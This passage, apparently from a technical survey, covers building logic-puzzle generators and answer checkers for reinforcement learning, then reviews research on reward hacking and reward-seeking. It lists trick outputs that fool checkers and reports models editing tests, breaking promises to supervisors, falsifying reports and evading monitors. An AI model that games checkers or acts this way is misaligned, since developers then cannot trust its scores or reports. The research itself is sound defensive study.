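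A uniqueness filter can also skew the answer distribution, as in the two-person knights-and-knaves example, so the developer should balance the answers after filtering.

If proving uniqueness takes too much computation, the checker can accept any valid solution. This avoids a second search, but a puzzle with many valid solutions is easier to solve by luck. A third option is a fixed rule that selects one answer, like the one the shortest-path task of Sileo and colleagues uses to choose between equally short paths. The prompt has to state such a rule, and the model has to do extra work to follow it.

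When the task is to discover a rule, the examples have to exclude other plausible rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates games in which a model draws a path across a grid and must work out which hidden rule makes a path valid. For each game, it lists some plausible wrong rules and ensures that each one conflicts with the stored solution to at least one level. A wrong rule that isn't on the list may still fit every level.

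### Duplicates under new names

To find puzzles that differ only in their names, a generator can convert each puzzle to a standard form, for example by trying every order of the people and keeping the version that comes first alphabetically. Eight people have 40,320 possible orders, so large puzzles need a faster method. The small two-person generator described earlier has 14 puzzles with a unique solution, but swapping the two people turns each puzzle into another of the 14, so only seven are distinct.

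Different random seeds can produce the same puzzle. *TRON* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes 520 generators of visual puzzles and states that no two training steps use the same instance because every seed is new. One of its simplest puzzles gives two angles of a triangle and asks for the third. If the angles are whole degrees, there are fewer than 16,000 possible pairs, so a long training run would repeat some of them with different colours or wording.

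Easy levels run out of new puzzles soonest. In one task by Zeng and colleagues, the model gets an ordering of d + 3 numbers at difficulty level d. The easiest level, where training starts, has only six different puzzles, and the next has 24. Removing duplicates at these levels leaves very little to train on, so a developer may have to allow repeats in training and keep those puzzles out of the test. Because the simplest kinds of puzzle recur most often, removing duplicates also changes the mix, and the answers may then need rebalancing.

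### Wording kept for the test

Using several templates for each kind of statement makes a model less likely to depend on one phrase. The generator has to choose the template independently of the answer, or the choice becomes a cue to the answer, as it did in JustLogic.

The same problem can affect irrelevant clues. MultiZebraLogic includes eight types, some worded like real clues and others, such as random facts, worded differently. A model could learn to ignore the second kind from their wording alone.

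A developer can test whether a model depends on wording by training it on, for example, nine templates and keeping another three for the test. If the model does worse on new puzzles that use the unfamiliar templates than on new puzzles that use the familiar ones, it has probably learned something specific to the familiar templates, unless the new wording is harder to read. Each extra template takes work, because somebody has to check that its English means the same as the puzzle's underlying structure.

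New wording doesn't test whether a model can handle new kinds of puzzle, so Ning and colleagues set aside four games that combine familiar rules in new ways and four with unfamiliar rules. Reinforcement learning improved a 27-billion-parameter model on both groups. The model's score on 17 private games with rules not used in training rose from 2.1 to 5.4, on a scale where 100 means solving the first five levels about as efficiently as people do. This gain is small, but it can't come from memorized levels.

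Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 others. Accuracy on the test environments rose with the number of training environments. Since one environment can produce unlimited puzzles, this suggests that variety between tasks matters more than the number of puzzles.

### Solving the puzzle as printed

Many of the wrong stored answers described earlier arose because the generator solved one puzzle and printed a different one. A second program can catch these errors by reconstructing the puzzle from the finished text, solving it, and comparing the result with the stored answer. This check would have exposed the errors in SynLogic's futoshiki grids, which usually violate the printed inequality signs, and in the calendar questions that print the wrong year. It requires a program that can parse every template the generator uses.

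Yang and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their generators calculate the answer before drawing the image, which they argue makes the reward exact. But SynLogic's futoshiki generator also had its answer before it added the inequality signs. Yang and colleagues' audit checks that images aren't blank, that the checker accepts the stored answer and that it rejects a fixed wrong one. These tests would not catch a triangle labelled with the wrong angle.

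The second program should also be independent of the first. If both used the solver behind Reasoning Gym's `syllogism` task, both would accept the same fallacies. Ning and colleagues generate two implementations of each rule from one description and compare them on every possible path across some test boards. They reject the rule if the implementations still disagree after four rounds of corrections. The comparison catches programming mistakes, but an error in the description could affect both implementations.

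### Filtering out guessable puzzles

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes a filter for questions with easily guessed answers. A model guesses the answer to each question eight times without writing out any reasoning, and the developers remove the question if any guess is right. They found that eight guesses were enough to remove most of the easily exploited questions.

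On yes/no puzzles, this filter removes almost every puzzle. A model that guesses at random gets all eight answers wrong with probability (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, so only about 39 of 10,000 puzzles would remain. These would be no harder to guess than the rest, because they were selected by chance.

A model biased toward one answer makes the result worse. If it outputs "yes" with probability q regardless of the puzzle, a puzzle whose answer is "yes" survives with probability (1 − q)⁸, and one whose answer is "no" survives with probability q⁸.

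| Chance of guessing "yes" | "Yes" puzzles that survive | "No" puzzles that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 0.007% | 5.8% |
| 90% | almost none | 43% |

In the last two rows, nearly every surviving puzzle has the answer "no", so the filter has turned a balanced set into one where a model can answer "no" every time and almost always be right. Moonshot AI avoided this by excluding true/false and multiple-choice questions altogether and filtering only the rest.

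The filter suits a collection of separately written questions, some of which are easier to guess than others. With a generator, it makes more sense to measure how often guesses succeed at each difficulty level and redesign the levels where they succeed too often. One option is to ask for a solution instead of asking whether one exists. Zeng and colleagues do this in a task where the model must write out a route that visits every point in a network once. Their generator builds the network around such a route, so there is always at least one. With ten points, a guesser has 3.6 million orders to choose from, though more than one may be valid.

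Ning and colleagues filter out easy levels with programs instead of a language model. They reject a level if any of their simple "greedy" strategies solves it or if random play solves it with probability above 0.004. The filters discarded 97% of candidate levels and kept 760, which implies about 25,000 candidates.

At the 0.004 limit, eight independent random attempts have about a 3% chance of solving a level, and 173 attempts have a 50% chance, so the limit protects a level only if there are few attempts. In some evaluations where models could run code, Ning and colleagues gave no credit for a level if a single piece of code had made three or more failed submissions.

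### A checklist and two design principles

Three rows of the checklist by Sileo and colleagues concern answers, cues and difficulty:

| Check | Warning signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is there one right answer, or one standard form of it? | Several correct answers, unresolved ties, or the same answer written in different ways | Add a convention for choosing one, or compare answers by meaning |
| Are the answers varied and free of shortcuts? | A dominant answer, low entropy, or a score well above chance from answer frequencies, words, length or formatting | Rebalance or diversify the answers, remove the cues, or drop that version of the task |
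| Can a model learn at this difficulty? | Reward collapses, training accuracy stays near zero, or harder levels make the model worse at other tasks | Limit the default settings to levels where the model can learn |

Checking how evenly a generator's answers are distributed takes many puzzles. The audit by Yang and colleagues measures answer entropy, but it used only four puzzles at each level it tested. In a balanced yes/no task, four puzzles will all have the same answer one time in eight. Estimating an answer's share to within 2 percentage points takes about 2,400 puzzles per level.

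Difficulty matters for leaks because a model that can't solve a puzzle can earn its reward only through luck or a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues start each environment at its easiest level and add the next level when at least 90% of rollouts at the current hardest level are correct. This keeps most puzzles within the model's ability, but a shortcut that gets 90% of answers right would also trigger the next level.

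They designed their 400 environments by two principles:

- **Teach a reasoning process.** A task can be useful even if a program does it better. A model that sorts a list without running code has to practise the steps.
- **Give the checker an advantage.** The checker can run programs when the model can't, and checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

They also set the difficulty levels so that harder problems include easier ones. A model that can sort N + 1 numbers, for example, can also sort N. None of this balances the answers, so a developer still has to check the blind baseline at every level.

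Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models write the environments, but found it hard to maintain quality without human help. The prompts were sometimes ambiguous, the generators unreliable and the checkers too fragile. The later pipeline by Ning and colleagues generates its own rules and levels, but it depends on extensive filtering, and its final audit includes human judges.

### Cues that no repair removes

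A developer can balance only the features that somebody has identified, and Zhang, Li and colleagues argued that cues are probably countless. Balancing features one at a time also leaves their combinations predictive. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorize the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and then misjudge "not very good".

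Because the right answer itself depends on a combination of features, balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn, as Schwartz and Stanovsky point out. They are writing about natural language, but the same limit applies to logic puzzles, where the complete puzzle always determines the answer. The realistic aim is to remove cues that make guessing the answer easier than solving the puzzle.

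More data also makes small biases easier to find. *Competency Problems* (2021) proves that if the selection of examples is at all biased, larger datasets are more likely to contain a statistically significant cue. Suppose the answer is "yes" in 50.5% of puzzles that contain a certain word. Among 1,000 such puzzles, this bias is about a third of the standard error and practically undetectable. Among a million, it is ten times the standard error. A model that used this cue would gain only half a percentage point, but it could combine many such cues.

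## Making checkers harder to fool

A well-balanced generator is of little use if the checker accepts wrong answers. A checker that compares outputs with a stored answer has four jobs. It finds the answer in the model's output, parses it (turns the text into a number, a list of roles or some other value), compares it with the stored answer, and handles errors. The table gives a typical fault for each job and a wrong output that would earn the reward when the stored answer is 12.

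| Job | Typical fault | Wrong output that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | Takes any number in the text | "I first got 12, but the answer is 15." |
| Parsing it | Accepts several answers | "12 or 15" |
| Comparing it | Allows too large an error, such as 5% | "12.4" |
| Handling errors | Gives credit after a crash | Any text that makes the parser crash |

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a stored answer directly can change the mathematical expression, so the checker may mark every output against the wrong value.

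Even a tolerance that looks strict can be too loose. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four mathematics checkers, one of which accepted an answer a when the stored answer was b if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0001 × |b|

For a stored answer of 500, the checker allows an error of 0.05, so it rejects 501. For 10,000 it allows an error of 1, so it accepts 10,001. In the test, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the stored answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could judge when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. Whole numbers therefore need an exact comparison. The hard setting of Reasoning Gym's sums, for example, has terms of four to six digits, so this tolerance would accept small mistakes in many of them.

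Checkers need a separate rule for crashes because a model can learn to cause them, as OLMo did with the language detector described earlier. Sileo and colleagues recommend that checkers "fail closed", meaning they give no credit when they can't reach a verdict.

A developer should still count crashes separately from rejections. The checker with the loose tolerance gave no verdict on 12.7% of the right answers Xin submitted, including every unreduced fraction (such as 12/36 for 1/3), but it accepted the rest. A single error rate would have hidden that it needed a better parser. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a checker look good, since one that crashes on every wrong answer would be recorded as rejecting them all.

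### Format exploits in Logic-RL

*Logic-RL*, the February 2025 study of reinforcement learning on knights and knaves, gives examples of malformed output from real training. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and everyone's role between another. With an early version of the format rules, the researchers saw seven kinds of exploit and responded with stricter rules. The three rules they describe seem to address these exploits:

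- **Each tag must appear exactly once and in the right order.** Some outputs skipped the reasoning section, and others went back to reasoning after giving an answer.
- **The reasoning section must contain genuine reasoning.** Some outputs guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning. Others repeated the question or filled the section with phrases such as "thinking process here".
- **The conclusion must be readable and easy to extract.** Some outputs put the reasoning in the answer section, added irrelevant nonsense, or gave the right answer in a form the checker couldn't extract.

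Only some of these let a wrong answer earn the reward. A model that skips the reasoning section may still give the right roles, and a right answer that the checker can't extract is a false negative. Repeated guessing is more dangerous because it can fool a checker that searches the whole output.

The final version gave 1 point for correct formatting, subtracted 1 for incorrect formatting, and scored the answer only if the formatting was correct.

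| Well-formatted output | Format | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every role right | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| At least one role wrong | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| No answer, or one the checker can't parse | +1 | −2 | −1 |

Under these scores, guessing is still better than not answering. On a three-person puzzle, a model that picks one of the eight possible assignments at random averages (1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × (−0.5), or about −0.06, while an output with no answer gets −1.

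The researchers call the result "nearly unhackable" based on monitoring the model's outputs. That seems too strong for the second rule, which enforces the format with regular expressions (patterns for matching text). These can count tags or detect a known placeholder, but they can't distinguish genuine reasoning from plausible filler. The evidence that the model learned to solve the puzzles is stronger. After it trained on puzzles with three to seven people, its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%, far more than guessing could achieve.

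The format rules also limited which models the researchers could use. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept breaking the rules by writing Python code blocks, even after the researchers penalized some of its formatting habits, so they chose a different model.

### Comparing a loose checker with a strict one

The Logic-RL researchers found their exploits by watching a model train. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looks for them before training with a method called fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. The method has four steps:

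1. Write some tasks with known answers.
2. Generate outputs of different types, such as an answer without a marker, two contradictory answers, or a number slightly off the right one. Record whether each output is really correct.
3. Run every output through a loose checker and a strict one.
4. Examine the outputs that only the loose checker accepts, add a check that would reject them, and repeat with new outputs.

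For simple arithmetic, the loosest checker accepted the first number it found anywhere in the text. Ray then added checks one at a time and counted how many of 120 wrong outputs still passed.

| Arithmetic checker | Wrong outputs accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first number in the text | 100 | 83% |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 | 23% |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 | 23% |
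| Also parses numbers strictly | 0 | 0% |

The third check made no difference here. Many of the contradictory outputs gave the right number first and a different final answer later, and a checker that reads only the marked answer already rejects those. The third check would still matter for an output with two marked answers. The benefit of each check depends on which others are already in place.

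The same method removed all the measured false positives from checkers for two other kinds of task. For tool calls, where a model must name a software tool and supply its inputs, the false-positive rate started at 87%, and checking the inputs' values reduced it the most. For short programs, the rate started at 55%. It fell to 26% when the checker stopped giving credit for just printing the expected result, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

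Ray also let a simple program search for exploits by choosing from a fixed set of answer templates, with only the reward as feedback. With the loose arithmetic checker, the program found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four attempts in all 100. A basic reinforcement-learning method that chose among the templates reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its choices.

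These are small constructed tasks with deliberately faulty checkers, so the 83% doesn't measure how often real checkers fail. The final zero covers only the types of wrong output that Ray generated, and Ray wrote the strict checker with those types in mind. No language model was trained in the study. The comparison also can't reveal a mistake that both checkers share, such as a wrong stored answer.

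Ray ran some of the outputs through existing open-source checkers. Math-Verify, a widely used mathematics checker from Hugging Face, accepted all 40 right outputs and 10 of 60 wrong ones. Those ten mentioned the right value in a sentence, but without the final-answer marker that Ray's rules require, so the disagreement is partly about the rules. Another checker, based on SymPy, also accepted all 40 right outputs but none of the wrong ones. A third accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them.

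### What strictness costs

The SymPy-based checker rejected no right answers in that small test, but strict rules often do reject right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this for three rule-based mathematics checkers. A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts.

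The checker's precision was about 99% or higher on a strong reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics collections, but its recall ranged from 78% to 95%. On general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%. For example, the checker rejected 45° when the stored answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. It also rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, the formula for the number of ways to choose four things from n, because the stored answer used the symbol for that number.

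Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, partly because they solved problems with more complicated answers. A checker that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves. In another audit, cited by Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

Many wrongful rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 stored answers without changing their meaning and scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it was supposed to handle. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these right answers. Two configurations of Math-Verify accepted 53.8% and 79.9%. In the better one, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections. It might accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop. Fixing this doesn't require accepting any wrong answers.

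### Using a language model as the checker

A language model can recognize equivalent answers that nobody wrote a rule for. Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by applying the rules first, then using a small language model to check only the answers the rules rejected. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three versions of the checker.

| Checker used in training | Best average score on six mathematics benchmarks | Did the model exploit the checker? |
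|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | No |
| Rules, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 | No |
| Rules, then the same small model fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6 | Yes |

The second version improved the score by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to the training time. Fine-tuning raised the small model's precision and recall on a fixed set of answers, but the fine-tuned model worked less well as a checker during training. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while the true reward, estimated by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The rules ran first and rejected these outputs, but the small model then accepted them.

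*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes a model that, after more than 500 training steps, answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model checkers gave that answer a high reward.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the checkers directly with 13 kinds of trick answer. Near-empty answers such as "{" fooled the fine-tuned checker 29.5% of the time and the general one 23.6%. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned checker less often than the general one (10.6% vs. 20.8%), although only the fine-tuned checker was exploited in training. These success rates show that a weakness exists, but they don't predict well whether a model will learn to exploit it during training.

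The checkers that were hardest to fool were discriminative ones, which output a verdict without writing any reasoning first. The larger of the two tested, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the trick answers in the six main categories. When the researchers used it in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate. This is encouraging, but it comes from one checker and one kind of task.

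Rule-based checkers therefore err mostly by rejecting right answers, while language models are more likely to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern in their survey, with exceptions. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. The rule-based checker for the train puzzles wrongly accepted lists of examples until the researchers renamed the trains.

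Language-model checkers can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* reports that the model judging MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for AI agents, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

Most generated puzzles don't need a language model to grade them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong grading model matters most when answers are hard to check by rule. Puzzle answers are usually numbers, grids, moves or short lists, which rules can check. The developer chooses the answer format and can state it in the prompt, so the checker can be strict about where the answer is and what it contains but ignore differences in order, spacing and capitalization. This removes many false negatives without adding exploitable false positives, which can do far more damage in training.

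### A test suite for one puzzle

The puzzle about Zoey and Riley is small enough to show a complete set of basic tests. Suppose the prompt asks for one marked final answer that gives each person's role, in any order. The checker should give these scores:

| Test | Final answer submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a sage. | 1 |
| Equivalent form | riley is a sage and zoey is a fool | 1 |
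| Wrong answer | Zoey is a sage, and Riley is a fool. | 0 |
| Partly right answer | Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a fool. | 0 |
| Empty answer | (nothing) | 0 |
| Nonsense | { | 0 |
| Two answers at once | Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a sage. Or Zoey is a sage, and Riley is a fool. | 0 |
| Crash | The right answer, with the comparison step replaced by code that always fails | 0, with an error in the log |

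The crash test deliberately uses the right answer. If the checker rewards it, the reward must come from the error handling, because the comparison never finished.

The exact-sentence checker described earlier would pass the tests for wrong, empty and nonsense answers but fail the tests for an equivalent form of the answer and for two answers given at once. Reasoning Gym's faulty Game of Life checker would fail the wrong-answer test in a similar suite. Puzzles with numerical answers need an extra test in which the stored answer is large and the output is off by one.

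Sileo and colleagues run a shorter set of tests automatically on all 50 of their generators. The tests confirm that stored answers get full marks, that the checker doesn't accept every unrelated answer, and that empty or malformed outputs don't crash it. The researchers point out that passing these tests doesn't show that the stored answers are correct.

Tests of a checker should cover more than one kind of puzzle, because the checker may treat different kinds of answer differently. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, tested the checker for a system that trains on generated questions about images. They wrote 18 outputs for each of 1,000 questions, including empty answers, negated answers, and conflicting answers in both orders. They had fixed the correct score in advance for 16 of the 18. The checker scored 15,780 of these 16,000 outputs correctly. All 220 mistakes were on multiple-choice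 questions, with two on each of 110 questions, so tests that used only the other question types would have missed them.

The repaired checker requires a complete option at the end of a multiple-choice answer, and passed all 16,000 tests. Liu and colleagues then used it to re-score 16,000 outputs from earlier training. Only one score changed, for an output that gave an answer and then continued with unfinished reasoning. The fault therefore had almost no effect on those runs, though a model could have learned to exploit it later. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's false positives and false negatives on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

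## From puzzle shortcuts to reward hacking in general

Repairing a checker closes a shortcut, but a model that has already trained on the flawed version keeps whatever it learned there. There are three main readings of what that might be:

- A habit tied to one task. The model makes a particular move, such as answering "yes" or listing the eastbound trains, because it earned the reward on those puzzles. Where the move isn't available, the habit has no effect.
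- A general readiness to exploit checks. When a task is hard, the model looks for a way past the test, and it may use different tricks on different tasks.
- A pursuit of reward as such. The model works out what will score well and does that, whether it means cheating or solving the task as intended.

Researchers call the third reading reward-seeking, which is easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates them with examples. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A language model that considers faking a test result, and refrains only because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking. Similarly, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, note that a model might always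 mark difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about how its work is scored. Whether a model cheats therefore doesn't establish whether it is seeking reward.

### What would tell them apart

If a model has learned to win the number game in Countdown-Code by changing the target, the three readings predict different results in new situations.

| New situation | Habit | Readiness to exploit | Pursuit of reward |
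|---|---|---|---|
| The same game, with the target locked but another flaw open | No cheating | Looks for the other flaw | Uses the other flaw if that seems likely to score |
| An unrelated task with a flaw of its own | No cheating | Cheats, especially when stuck | Cheats if that seems likely to score |
| A task with no flaw, where the grader prefers one harmless style and the user prefers another | No change | No change | Adopts the grader's style |

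Only the last situation distinguishes a readiness to exploit from a pursuit of reward. Hacking on the training task itself doesn't distinguish them, because all three readings predict it. For example, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit four games with different built-in vulnerabilities, including one that allowed reward tampering.

The puzzle experiments mostly bear on the first two readings. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* concludes that training often reinforced superficial heuristics, which fits the idea of a habit. Two other results fit better with a readiness to exploit. Cheating carried over from Countdown-Code to other programming problems, and GPT-5 Mini used lists more at higher reasoning effort. None of these experiments varied what the model had learned about its grader.

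### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, designed a test of the third kind. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why they didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt. A capable model may recognize such a statement as a test and choose what it thinks the testers want to see.

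They instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The documents describe these preferences but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

The opposing preference is essential because, in early experiments with only one party, models inferred that the others would want the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please the user.

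The measure compares the two copies:

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, other party opposes it) − logit R(grader opposes f, other party prefers it)

Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, R is the share of outputs that have it, and "logit" means the log-odds. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when R is already close to 0 or 1.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had started from a base model that already favoured the grader.

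They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not just more responsive to the documents in general. The growth was clear in two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely, and the results were mixed in the other two.

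A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
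| Gap, calculated from these rates | 0.75 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken promises at about the same rate before reading any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The rate stayed almost unchanged when the documents said that the developers, but not the grader, demanded honesty. A task about falsifying reports gave a similar result, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

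These results are good evidence that the late checkpoint's behavior depended on what it had learned about the grader, but they don't show why. The definition of reward-seeking used here covers both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### Do hackers become reward-seekers?

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. In one style choice, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three rival parties, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Nothing in the documents mentioned editing tests, so that habit can't explain the change.

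This seems to conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's view that the same two base models had learned only a set of tricks. But both could be right, because a model that has learned what the grader prefers may readily adopt that preference and still be poor at discovering new exploits.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that the hacking seen in practice is nearly always specification gaming. The model finds an unintended way to appear to satisfy the task, such as hard-coding test results, and doesn't try to maximize the reward signal itself. Turner cites an earlier experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

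A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because a model that mentions reward may only be describing what would count as finishing the task. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning from o3's training with so many layers of guesses about the testers' intentions that it would support almost any interpretation.

The o3 results don't refute Turner, whose claim concerns a stronger kind of reward-seeking. A model that chooses double quotation marks because the grader scores them higher might never try to overwrite the number that records its reward. But since 2022, Turner has come to consider direct optimization of reward more likely, partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore reinforce thoughts about reward from the start.

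Motives other than reward-seeking could also produce high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training might favour, and adds that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

The o3 trend also comes from a single training run. A first attempt to reproduce it, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is ambiguous, because they had to adjust their documents and training method many times before their measurements became reliable. Olmo 3 may also show little of the effect, since neither size of the model passed the train puzzles by listing examples. Either way, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that all RLVR has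 the effect seen in o3.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

Models that learn to cheat on tests might also misbehave in situations that have nothing to do with tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported this in models that learned to hack in coding environments from real model development. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of this line of work, training that rewarded overt hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues for the risk that hacking could generalize to sabotaging research.

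Other researchers have found such effects less consistently. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports wider misalignment in models including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. The most serious examples came from a setting that used prompts, and the highest overall rates came from some runs that used synthetic documents. Yudelson and Ivanov, who used reinforcement learning alone, found no egregious misalignment. Misalignment may therefore depend on the text about hacking that a model is given before or during training, as well as on the hacking itself.

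One mitigation MacDiarmid and colleagues studied is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The hack then no longer violates the instructions, so training on it is less likely to teach the model to defy them. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models still generalized badly. A similar instruction worked well on Countdown-Code, where the model almost never hacked after Khalifa and colleagues removed the instruction.

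If reward hacking spreads to other behavior because the model learns to defy instructions, some puzzle leaks should affect behavior elsewhere much more than others. Answering "knave" whenever a speaker uses "and" breaks no instruction, and a model could learn the cue without any sign that the developer would object. Replacing the test program is much closer to the hacks that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. A skewed puzzle generator is therefore more likely to teach a narrow habit, while an editable test program is more likely to teach a general readiness to exploit flaws. This is an inference from how inoculation seems to work, and the coding results don't test it directly.

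Hu and colleagues propose another mitigation, GRAFT. Penalizing the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT instead puts what the model learns from detected hacks into a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, the method could also prevent hacks that the monitors had missed. This suggests that detected and undetected hacks depended partly on the same parameters, as one would expect if the model had learned something broader than separate tricks.

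### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

The mix of training tasks may affect which of the three a model learns. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything that some rollouts have and others lack, such as reasoning about the grader.

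The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows how such an account can work. It splits the change in a trait into selection, which depends on how the trait is associated with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait itself. For a trait that a rollout either has or lacks, the selection part is proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Here p is the share of rollouts with the trait, and r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards with and without it. If 10% of rollouts mention the grader and average a reward of 0.6 while the rest average 0.5, the result is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the trait spreads. A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the higher reward and only happens to accompany good answers.

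*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the Price equation on a model that learned grade-school mathematics with GRPO. The researchers tracked three features of the model's internal activations over 20 training steps and prevented the features from changing, so that only selection could act. Each feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, though the size and course of the change varied. The test was small and did not involve reward-seeking.

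Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is because a trick that works on only one task has fewer rollouts in which to develop as the number of tasks grows. If a developer divides 10,000 rollouts evenly, such a trick has 1,000 rollouts when there are 10 tasks, but only 10 when there are 1,000 tasks. A strategy that works on every task has all 10,000 in both cases.

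*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached the same prediction with a toy model. In the toy model, each rollout is either reward-seeking or not, and the model being trained improves at each kind separately. Reward-seeking can win if it scores better from the start or improves faster. If it has either advantage and transfers between environments at least as well as task-specific skill, it can win from a lower starting frequency when training is more varied. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that progress in one kind of rollout never helps the other. It proposes testing the toy model on language models with a known initial tendency to seek reward, first in single environments and then in growing sets.

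Broad puzzle collections such as Reasoning Gym and RLVE provide the kind of training the prediction concerns. But honest reasoning also works across environments. One commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which generalizes well and doesn't involve seeking reward. Zeng and colleagues' results also show that variety in training improves useful skills.

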